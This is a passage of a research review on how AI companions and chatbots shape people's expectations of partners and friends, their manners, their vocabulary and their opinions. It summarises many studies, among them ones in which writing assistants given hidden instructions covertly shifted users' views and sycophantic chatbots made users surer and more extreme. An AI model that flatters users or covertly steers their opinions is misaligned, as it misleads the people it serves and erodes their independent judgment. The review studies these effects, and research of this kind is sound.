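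In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) studied an AI boyfriend that the Chinese social and dating app Soul offers to all its users. Between January and May 2025, they interviewed 15 women and one man, aged 19 to 38, who had used it for at least three weeks. They also analysed 56 of the character's public posts, and Lai kept a diary of her conversations with it.

They report an "ideal partner effect", in which the AI's attentiveness raised users' standards for real partners and made dating seem less worthwhile. They don't say how many users this affected, and they quote only one, who said that if she could not find someone like the AI, "maybe I'd rather not date at all".

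The same woman had complained that the AI called her "baby" from the start, and it once called her by a stranger's name. Her ideal partner therefore seems to come as much from her imagination as from the product. Other users responded to such failures by expecting less of the AI. One joked about its goldfish memory, and others began to treat it as a tool. These lower expectations applied to the app, and Lai and Cheon do not report that anyone became more tolerant of forgetfulness in men.

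Their study also gives little support to the prediction that companions teach people to expect fast intimacy. Several women found the AI's early declarations forced because they expected closeness to develop slowly. Lai and Cheon connect this to *hanxu*, a Chinese ideal of reserve. The women judged the AI by an existing norm of courtship, much as participants in the farewell experiment compared a clingy companion to a bad friend.

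Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 users, mostly women, recruited through Chinese social media and living in Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. Users switched between seeing their companions as "machine" and "partner" as it suited them. One woman was hurt when her AI partner chatted happily with someone else during a role-played date, which she saw as disloyal. Another enjoyed her companion more once she regarded it as an AI and not a living being. How much a companion affects what someone expects of friends and partners may therefore change from week to week, and may fall whenever the companion disappoints her.

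### Asking less of friends

There is less evidence about friends, and it mostly doesn't support the example of the woman whose friend was slow to reply. Neither Chen and Hiniker nor Lai and Cheon describe a user who came to find a friend's late reply rude. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants did say that her companion spared her the anxiety of waiting for replies from friends, most of whom lived in other cities, but she blamed the delays on everyone being busy.

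Several participants had turned to a companion to avoid burdening their friends, and were asking less of those friends than before. One worried about boring people with her problems. Another, who had depression and anxiety, knew that her friends preferred her cheerful and did not blame them, since "people have their own needs too". A third liked getting her "socialization for the day" without bothering anybody.

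Even if nobody becomes more demanding, companions could still weaken the expectation that friends listen, which is the opposite of the effect in the original example. If people take their troubles to a companion, their friends get fewer requests to listen and may come to think that friends don't ask this of each other. None of these studies followed users' friends, so this is only a possibility.

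Some users did judge their friends less favourably. One of the women on Soul preferred the AI because it was "quicker and more convenient" than her human friends. But she was describing a better alternative rather than a higher comparison level, since she didn't say that she now expected her friends to be quicker.

### A survey of people with partners

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group, 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen percent said they often chatted with an AI that acted like a committed romantic partner. Half of those who used such companions wished their human partner behaved more like the AI. Among frequent users, 60 percent wished this, and 68 percent wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI.

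These are the most direct figures on how companions compare with partners, but a wish is weaker than an expectation. Someone may wish her husband were as funny as her favourite comedian without feeling let down when he is not. The question also cannot show whether using the AI caused the wish. A person whose partner rarely listened might have had that wish for years and downloaded the app because of it.

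The researchers also compared people who often both chatted and role-played with a romantic AI (about 9 percent of the sample) to everyone else. The table shows the estimated share of each group with a high-quality relationship, adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Measure of the human relationship | Regular users of a romantic AI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
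| High satisfaction | 57% | 49% |
| High stability | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |

Regular users were more satisfied, whereas they should have been less satisfied if companions mainly worked by raising the comparison level. Lower stability together with higher satisfaction fits better with the AI serving as an attractive alternative. The comparison isn't a clean test, however. The difference in satisfaction came only from physical intimacy, and the lower rating for communication could mean that users had begun to expect better listening or that their partners were bad listeners to begin with.

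The two institutes that published the survey promote marriage and family life, and in their report they call relationships with AI "counterfeit". They state in a heading that AI partners decrease the stability of real relationships, but in the text below it they correctly acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the AI partners or the instability came first.

No survey, diary study or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured people's expectations of human partners before and after they started using a companion. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research on romantic chatbots as in its infancy and reliant on observational data. Randomised trials of chatbot use have instead measured outcomes such as loneliness and time spent with other people. A long-running survey of couples could help fill the gap by asking participants each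 year what they expect of a partner, then comparing those who later start using a companion with similar people who do not.

### Whether higher standards are a loss

Even if companions raise people's standards, some people may benefit. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants described unsupportive families, and several had been unhappy with human partners. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube discussions about AI intimacy, argues that people who have experienced emotional neglect find a companion's reliability restorative. Someone whose past relationships averaged 3 out of 10 may be content with a partner who rates 4. If a companion raises her standard to 5.4, she becomes dissatisfied, but she may also leave a partner who treats her badly.

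The benefit depends on whether people can meet the new standard. Many can listen to a partner after work, but nobody can listen at any hour and never need anything in return. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which young adults with unrealistic expectations were less committed to their relationships and less satisfied with them. The same companion could teach one person to expect basic consideration and another to expect obedience, and it seems to have taught both to the man who wanted comfort and obedience.

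Users may also have held these standards before they tried a companion. A person who has always wanted a partner to listen has more reason than most to seek out a companion, and in an interview she may credit the companion with a preference she already had. Chen and Hiniker warn against reading their participants' accounts as evidence of cause and effect. The man who wanted to be comforted traced that wish to his mother as well as to his AI girlfriend.

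Randomly assigning people to use companions would solve this problem, but the participants might never grow attached. According to Smith and colleagues, studies of existing users tend to reach positive conclusions, while people assigned to a chatbot tend to lose interest. In one two-week study of new Replika users, conversations shrank from about 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day onward. An experiment could therefore find no change in participants' standards even if companions do change the standards of people who become attached.

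### The record of pornography and romance fiction

People made similar claims about pornography and romance fiction long before AI companions existed. Willoughby and colleagues cite over two decades of research linking regular pornography use to unrealistic expectations of sex and dissatisfaction with partners. Much of this research, like their own survey, is correlational, and dissatisfied people may watch more pornography.

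In the best-known experiment, published in 1989, the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues reported that men in relationships rated their partners as less attractive, and said they loved them less, after looking at erotic pictures of other women. But in 2017 Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with larger samples and did not find the effect. Looking briefly at such pictures does not seem to change how men see their partners, though this is weak evidence about the effect of months of daily conversation with an AI companion.

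Cause and effect are also hard to separate in research on romance novels and films, because people with idealised views of love may choose more romances. Soul's AI boyfriend provides an unusual comparison, because the company modelled him on the domineering chief executive, a stock character of East Asian romance. Some of the women Lai and Cheon interviewed found him condescending and controlling. Popular fiction had apparently not made them want such a man, and talking to an artificial one seems to have put them off.

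### Personal standards and social norms

The woman on Soul who would rather not date had raised her own standard for a partner, but a norm depends on what people believe others do and expect. The researchers did not ask users in any of these studies what they thought most people expect of a partner or a friend, so the studies give no direct evidence that companions have changed a norm.

Secrecy makes it harder for a private standard to spread. In the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, 30 percent of regular users said their partner knew nothing about their AI companion, and another 25 percent said their partner knew only part of it. A man who does not know his girlfriend has an AI boyfriend cannot tell that she is comparing him with it, and neither can their friends.

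Soul is less private, because many women talk to the same AI boyfriend and post their conversations where others can see them. The character therefore has a shared audience, much like a soap opera's. Users learned from the posts that he said similar sweet things to other women, some of whom called themselves his wife. Lai wrote in her diary that she felt betrayed, and users began to see him as a "player". The posts gave users shared knowledge about the product. They might also have led readers to believe that other women now expect men to answer at 2 a.m., but Lai and Cheon did not ask about this.

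A dissatisfied user can still spread her new standard by complaining to her boyfriend. But many people in these studies instead took their troubles to the AI, lost interest in dating, or talked to their partner less, which gave nobody else a clear reason to change.

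## Whether habits learned with chatbots carry over to other people

A companion may change how its user treats people even if it doesn't change what she expects of them. Someone who interrupts a chatbot's answers every evening, or gives it orders without saying please, might start doing the same to her friends. Her friends would notice the rudeness, whereas she could keep higher standards for partners to herself. If enough people behaved this way, others would have reason to think it was normal.

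### How a habit could carry over

In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Princeton psychologists Guingrich and Graziano (2024) describe two ways that behavior toward a chatbot could affect behavior toward people. A man who shouts at a chatbot after a bad day might be practicing, which would make him more likely to shout at his family, or relieving his anger, which would make him treat them better. Guingrich and Graziano think practice is more likely, because research on catharsis has found that venting anger does not make people less aggressive and can make them more so. Good habits, such as confiding in others, could also carry over through practice.

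They also argue that carry-over depends on whether the user thinks of the chatbot as having a mind like hers. If she does, she makes sense of it using the same ideas she uses to understand people, so habits she forms with it carry over to them. If she thinks of it as a program, they don't. The theory therefore predicts the most carry-over among users who find their companion most humanlike.

One experiment they describe partly fits this. The 184 participants played a video game with a partner and then decided how generous to be to a stranger. A helpful partner made participants more generous if they thought it was human, but less generous if they thought a computer controlled it.

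Displacement is a simpler possibility because it involves no learning. Time with a companion can replace time with friends, so a user's friendships could weaken even if her manners stayed the same.

### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the best test of a companion app against a control group. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and did their task an average of 6.6 days a week. The results cover the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

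The Replika and word-game groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people were with their friendships, family and community. They also did not differ in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The only difference was that the Replika group had a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. Chatting may have made people keener to see others, or just needier, but it did not seem to satisfy their wish for company.

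Guingrich and Graziano give more weight to a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted more company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (correlation 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives (0.52). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two variables is explained by a third, found that seeing the chatbot as humanlike accounted for about 57 percent of the link between wanting company and reporting social effects.

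The link between finding Replika humanlike and reporting larger social effects is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. The study assigned people to Replika or word games at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. It did not assign people to find Replika humanlike, and those who did may simply be people who give high ratings. Some of the word-game players also credited the games with something like a mind. They too reported larger social effects, and in the mediation analysis the link was as strong for the games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships by seeming human, so much of the link probably reflects how people answer surveys.

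The measure of social effects also doesn't distinguish harm from help. Participants rated the effect on their social interactions and relationships from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from the neutral answer, 4. Answers of 2 and 6 therefore both score 2. When the researchers did separate harm from help, people who found Replika more humanlike reported more helpful effects, but their social health scores were no better or worse than other people's.

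Few participants became attached to the chatbot, as is common when researchers assign people to use one. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a survey said they had kept using it, while 40 of 65 word-game players said they had kept playing.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A larger trial is a more direct test of leverage because it compared versions of the same chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, for a total of nine conditions. The researchers created the two voice personalities with system prompts.

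The table separates differences between randomly assigned groups from correlations. The figures are regression coefficients. The scales run from 1 to 4 for loneliness, 0 to 5 for socialising and 1 to 5 for dependence. A dash means the researchers reported no reliable result.

| Comparison | Type of evidence | Loneliness | Socialising with people | Emotional dependence on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
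| Neutral voice, compared with text | Randomised | −0.04 | – | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Randomised | −0.03 | – | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Randomised | +0.03 | – | −0.06 |
| More time with the chatbot each day | Correlation | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | Correlation | – | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Thinking the chatbot cared about one's feelings | Correlation | – | +0.05 | – |

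The differences between the randomly assigned settings were tiny, and none of these settings reliably changed how much people socialised. The comparisons may also be biased, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the settings themselves affected. People chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

People who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less, but this may be because people with few friends are more willing to befriend a chatbot. People who thought the chatbot cared about their feelings socialised more, so seeing a chatbot as humanlike was not always correlated with socialising less.

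Across all nine conditions, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. Chatbot use may have displaced time with other people, but every participant used a chatbot, so the change could equally have come from the holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Treating the next person worse

Neither trial measured how participants treated anyone. Two shorter studies did, within minutes of a conversation with a chatbot.

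In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had American supervisors use ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints, then ask it for advice on a related dilemma. They told some participants to praise the chatbot's work, some to blame it and say it should be ashamed, some to express anger, and the rest to stay neutral. Each participant then emailed an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Two raters who did not know which group each participant was in scored 151 of the emails from 1 to 5.

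Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for emails from people who had praised it. The first group's emails also scored higher for hostility (2.08 and 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 and 1.61). The gap in negative emotion is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a short task, though even the harsher emails were fairly mild.

The result favours practice over relief, since people who blamed the chatbot were harsher with Jamie than people who praised it. But Bernays and colleagues report a difference only between blame and praise, not between either of them and the neutral tone, so praise may have made people kinder without blame making them harsher. The researchers also assigned the tone, and participants told to shame a chatbot over one company mishap may have guessed that the researchers wanted a stern email about the next.

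People can be harsher after talking to a machine even without any such instruction. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,261 people spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but some participants thought it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI were more demanding toward it, and then gave lower marks to a caption by someone else, whom they believed to be human. The difference was 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations, and it appeared even when participants thought the other person would never see the mark.

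This experiment suggests that people who treat a machine worse sometimes go on to treat other people worse too, a possibility the cooperation games did not test. However, no comparison group worked alone, so a few minutes with a supposed person may instead have made people more generous than usual. Tey and colleagues also did not test how long the effect lasts. The finding that flattery makes people less willing to repair a quarrel has the same limitation, because researchers measured willingness straight after the conversation.

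### Seeing people as more like machines

A user might treat people worse without having practised any bad behaviour. Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that seeing a machine as having feelings is enough. The user still sees the machine as less human than a person, but she puts both in roughly the same category, and her idea of a person shifts a little toward the machine.

In the first of five experiments, 195 people watched a video of a robot either dancing, which made it seem more capable of feeling, or running an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance were more willing to support harsh conditions for workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Their average was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 for those who saw the obstacle course.

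Two other experiments involved real choices. In one, 280 people read that AI was either good or bad at understanding emotions, then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card that they might win. Of those who had read that AI was good at understanding emotions, 65 percent chose Amazon's card, compared with 52 percent of the others. In the other experiment, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for human staff. Of those who read that the assistant could adapt to customers' emotions, 37 percent donated, compared with 50 percent of those who read that it could not.

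If Kim and McGill are right, a warm companion could make its user colder toward people, whereas if habits carry over through practice, she would pick up its warmth or at least extend to people the good manners she uses with it. The effect would also depend on design. It reversed when the dancing robot had abilities no human has, such as X-ray vision, and did not appear with an AI that was good at medical diagnosis but not at emotions. A company might therefore reduce the effect by making a companion seem less like a person.

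These encounters were brief, though, and mostly with a video or a written description. Nobody talked to the machine. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports, from four other studies, that people who tend to see objects as human also tend to dehumanise other people, but this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. It is also hard to reconcile with the Replika trial, where people who found the chatbot more humanlike said it had helped their relationships. The effect may apply more to warehouse workers and call-centre staff than to friends, whose feelings are harder to overlook.

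### Children and voice assistants

Years before ChatGPT, parents worried that children who gave orders to Alexa and Siri would start talking to people the same way. The University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reports that Google and Amazon responded with politeness features, including one from Google that reminded children to say "the magic word". Many psychologists thought the worry was exaggerated. In a survey by the Digital Wellness Lab, most parents said their children often or always said "please" or "thank you" to a voice assistant.

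The most informative experiment is reported in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021). An animated character taught 22 children aged 5 to 10 to say an invented word, "bungo", whenever it spoke too slowly. The children then talked to a second character, to a parent and to a researcher they had not met, each of whom also slowed down. Nobody reminded the children of the word.

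| Listener | Share of children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 77% |
| Parent, in the lab | 68% |
| Parent, at home | 55% |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 18% |

Children can learn a habit from a machine and use it with people, but the children in this study adapted it. They said "bungo" to their parents warmly, as a shared joke, and mostly didn't say it to the researcher, who was a stranger. *Alexa Siri make kids bossier* (University of Washington, 2021) reports that they often waited patiently for the researcher to finish. This is good evidence that children keep track of whom they are talking to, although "bungo" was a playful new word rather than a rude habit, and the sample was very small.

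A longer study, described in Guingrich and Graziano's 2024 paper, was less reassuring. It covered 18 families who used a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. Children who gave it loud commands sometimes used the same aggressive tone with friends and family, and one parent thought a son shouted at home because shouting worked on Google. But the study had no comparison group, so the children might have shouted anyway.

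Adults seem to be less affected. Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* reports that Nathan Burton and James Gaskin expected ordering assistants around to affect how adults treat people, but found little sign of it. They concluded that adults do not see such assistants as human enough for the habit to carry over. This may not be true of companions that people call their partners.

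### What a few weeks can show about years

The two long trials make it unlikely that a month of light use badly damages most people's social lives, but they provide much less evidence about slow changes. The Replika trial required three and a half hours of chatting in total, and participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged about two and a half. Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour a day reaches three and a half hours in a week.

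Small effects might build up or fade. Suppose each week with a companion makes a user 0.02 standard deviations more impatient with her friends. If none of this wears off, she will be about one standard deviation more impatient after a year. If a tenth of the total change wears off each week, because her friends keep reminding her how people behave, the change will level off at 0.2. After three weeks it would be at most 0.06 in either case, and a simple comparison of two groups would need almost 9,000 people to detect it reliably. With 155 people, the Replika trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 or more.

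The effect of a lasting change of 0.2 standard deviations would depend on how many people use companions. Suppose impatience follows a bell curve and the most impatient 10 percent of people scold their friends for slow replies. A shift of 0.2 would raise that share to 14 percent among users. If 6 percent of adults are users, the share among all adults would rise only from 10 to 10.2 percent, a change few people would notice. If a third of teenagers are users, the share among all teenagers would rise to 11.3 percent.

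These changes are far too small to tip a norm on their own. In Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group. For a quarter of those teenagers to complain, 55 percent of the companion users among them would have to. That would take a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, twice the gap between the emails of people who had blamed ChatGPT and those who had praised it. In a group of friends who all use companions, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations would be enough.

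The calculation leaves out how complaints spread from person to person, which could make the eventual change larger than what companions cause directly. A trial that assigns companions to individuals would tend to miss this, because a habit that spread beyond users would also change the control group and shrink the difference between the two groups. To detect the spread, researchers would have to assign companions to whole schools or circles of friends and measure how the members who never used one behave.

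## Effects on how people speak, write and argue

A habit learned from chatbots that spread to non-users would probably be easiest to notice in speech, because researchers can count words in recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots might also change people's opinions on public questions, or their standards for disagreement, such as whether it is acceptable to tell a friend that they are in the wrong. Only the standards are social norms, but they are the hardest to measure, and most of the evidence concerns words and opinions.

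### Words that ChatGPT favours

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve". The spread of "delve" in writing shows little about people's own vocabulary, because they may have pasted the chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked at podcasts instead in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to April 2026. They trained a classifier to pick out unscripted conversation, which left 824,634 episodes.

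The study identified the words ChatGPT favours by comparing word counts in human-written texts before and after GPT models polished them. For each favoured word, it then built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words ChatGPT does not favour, chosen so that the mix followed the same path as the favoured word before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the favoured word later became more common than the mix, ChatGPT is a plausible cause. The table shows the gap for "delve".

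| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology and weak in the general sample. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then, and found no such rise.

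A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), gives partial support. It compared episodes of 17 podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in all. As a group, 20 words associated with AI became moderately more common, while their synonyms did not. But six of the 20 became less common, including "crucial" and "realm". "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too few for a reliable result. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the language was shifting anyway.

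An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that a chatbot can cause this kind of borrowing. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the AI's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. People also pick up words from each other, and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that ChatGPT users adapt to its style about as much as they would to another person's.

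### Why a borrowed word is not a norm

People who borrow a chatbot's word must have encountered its language somewhere, perhaps second-hand. A norm also requires beliefs about what others do and expect. Someone who says "delve" need not think that other people say it, or that they would mind if she said "explore". In the picture game, only 15 of the 496 players noticed the chatbot's choice of words, so the rest are very unlikely to have thought that anyone expected them to copy it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) makes a similar distinction between adopting an AI's vocabulary and letting it make one's decisions.

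The later decline of "delve" looks more like the effect of a norm. Its use peaked around mid-2024, when people were starting to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers then avoided it because they did not want to sound inauthentic, which would mean they cared what listeners thought. If so, a norm formed against a word that ChatGPT had spread. This is uncertain because OpenAI also replaced its free model at about that time, and its later models use "delve" much less.

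OpenAI does not seem to have meant to spread "delve" in the first place, so its rise is an example of influence without leverage.

### Writing assistants with a slant

Opinions are closer to what a company might want to steer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media was good for society and to others that it was bad.

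People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the people who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But the assistant also affected their answers in a later survey, where 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30 percent of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

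*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, an assistant that favoured standardised testing moved users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments as a list did. Opinions also moved among the about 30 percent of users who accepted none of the assistant's words.

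The second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks in advance and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. It also warned some participants before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This suggests that labels would not protect people, though nobody has shown that the shifts last for more than a short time.

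These experiments measured people's own opinions, which matter less for norms than their beliefs about what others think. An assistant may also affect those beliefs, because other people read what its users write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their view (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026). The writers edited 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time.

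Over 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but also 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. People who judge public opinion by reading such posts might therefore think the public is more opinionated and friendlier than it is, but the study did not ask readers about the public as a whole.

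### Flattery and certainty

A chatbot with no view of its own can still shift opinions by agreeing with everyone. Suppose a man is 60 percent sure that a new school policy has failed, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He asks a chatbot, and it gives him three examples of failure. If he takes them for a fair sample, and each would be twice as likely to turn up if the policy had failed, his odds double three times to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. But the chatbot chose the examples to fit his view and would have found three either way, so they should not have made him more confident.

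*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes this problem mathematically and tests it with a task in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to supply confirming examples. People's confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points after they used the ordinary chatbot, a small effect.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on politics, from three experiments with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.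 The later experiments added other topics and newer models, including Claude and Gemini.

Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a questioning chatbot made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the validating chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but saw the questioning one as highly biased.

The third experiment separated the effects of validation and facts. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the chatbot more enjoyable. A company might therefore be able to keep its chatbot pleasant while making it present both sides.

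### Whether disagreement starts to feel hostile

When the woman's friend finally replies, the friend might say that the manager had a point. After months with a companion that always agreed with her, the woman might take this as an attack. If many people reacted this way, frankness between friends could come to seem rude. No experiment appears to have tested whether talking to an agreeable chatbot makes ordinary disagreement seem hostile.

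*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In one of its studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to make that person understand than those who had used the neutral one.

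Another of their studies lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people and did not feel reliably less understood by them, but they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. This fits the idea of a comparison level, because they were less satisfied with much the same social contact.

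Being harder to please is different from seeing hostility in others, however. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people surer they are right, which is a reason to expect impatience with critics, but that finding does not measure how criticism feels.

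One small experiment suggests the opposite. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot supported their views, opposed them or gave both sides. People with the supportive chatbot later used more agreeable language with their human partner. Those whose chatbot opposed their views trusted it less but were more likely to change their minds.

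Users of agreeable chatbots could become more agreeable and expect more agreement in return. These changes would favour a norm against contradicting people, without anyone becoming hostile. Song and colleagues' experiment covered only the discussion that followed, so it cannot show whether this happens.

### Chatbots that help people disagree

Chatbots can also help people by contradicting them. Earlier experiments had found that a conversation with an AI could substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who held such beliefs. The conversations still reduced belief when people knew the AI was trying to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when the AI sent only one message.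 The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or arguments.

Rapport and storytelling did not explain the larger changes of mind, so a chatbot probably does not need to befriend people to persuade them. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can correct mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that a companion would teach its user how to disagree.

Chatbots can also change how people see their political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans became less hostile to the other party after talking to a chatbot that played one of its supporters. These chatbots differed from the control chatbots more in what they said, which often contradicted stereotypes of their party, than in how friendly they were. This finding is more relevant to norms than most research on opinions, because it concerns what people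 believe about others. A company could also use such a chatbot to mislead people, since the "typical" opponent it plays need not resemble a real one.

Another approach is to help people phrase their own messages. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), pairs of political opponents chatted online, and an AI assistant offered one person in each pair three ways to reword a message more considerately. The writer could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original. The assistant improved the conversations without changing participants' views on policy.

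Real users do not always cooperate when a chatbot tries to influence them. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots approached people who had posted toxic comments and tried to get them to reflect. In the first wave, 12 percent of the conversations included some reflection and 29 percent included hostility. In a second wave, with redesigned chatbots, 34 percent included reflection and 11 percent included hostility. The redesign may not explain all of this change, because the people in the two waves may have differed. People who reflect in a conversation with a chatbot also may not behave better in later arguments.

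### Whether design sets the direction

The design of an AI can clearly affect which way it shifts people's words and opinions. Researchers got people to say "mug" or "cup", think better or worse of social media, and feel more or less sure of their politics, mostly by changing a few lines of the AI's instructions. A company could do the same, and the failed warnings suggest that telling users would not reliably prevent the effect.

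Commercial products do not seem to differ this much by choice, though. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and found no case where two of them clearly changed readers' impressions in opposite directions. They think the most likely cause is that all three companies train on human preferences. Asking the models to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help. They also had the model write several versions and used the one that a reward model predicted would distort the writer's stance least. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 59 to 49 percent.

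A company that wanted to encourage franker discussion might also put off some users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. A chatbot that stayed warm but gave both sides might put off fewer users, if Rathje and colleagues are right that people enjoy the validation and not the slanted facts.

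It is unknown whether AI companions strengthen or weaken the norm that friends should voice disagreement. Researchers could test this by assigning some people a companion that always agrees and others one that sometimes objects, then asking both groups whether most people their age think a friend should say, "Your manager had a point."

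## How far rivals, users, stigma and law limit the leverage

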